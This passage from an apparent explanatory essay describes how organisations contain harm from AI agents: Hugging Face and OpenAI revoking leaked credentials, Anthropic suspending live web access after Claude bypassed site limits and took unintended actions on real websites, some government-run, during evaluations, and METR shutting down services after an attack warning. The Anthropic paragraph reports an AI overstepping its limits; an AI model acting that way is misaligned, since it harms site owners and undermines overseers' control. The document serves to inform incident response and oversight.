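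OpenAI was slower to connect the events. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the newly disclosed attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19, during its own investigation, it began revoking affected credentials. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

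Hugging Face disabled the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents held them and without help from the agents' operator. If it had waited for the operator to get in touch, the credentials would have stayed valid for at least four days after the disclosure.

### Switching off a capability for every agent

Revoking credentials doesn't help when an agent causes harm without using any. Many public web pages accept form submissions from anyone, so the owner has no credential to revoke and can only cut off the agent's connection to the page.

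In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). US government agencies ran some of the websites. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It didn't name the organisations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

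Suspending live web access makes more sense as a way to gain time than as a response to the damage, since Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Any new session could repeat the behaviour, and a correction given to one session wouldn't carry over to the next. Cutting off access applies to every evaluation at once, including those nobody has examined yet. But evaluations without the live web are less like real work, so they may miss problems that appear only in real work.

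METR made a similar choice in May 2026, when someone warned it that attackers were targeting its systems. It turned off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data before working out how far the attack had gone. It found no sign that the attackers had reached any private data.

Restoring services proved harder to get right than shutting them down. METR brought one service back after a few days without noticing that it contained a bug that could expose unpublished data. An independent researcher later reported the bug, and METR took the service down again and paid the researcher a reward. The attackers had not returned to the service while it was back up.
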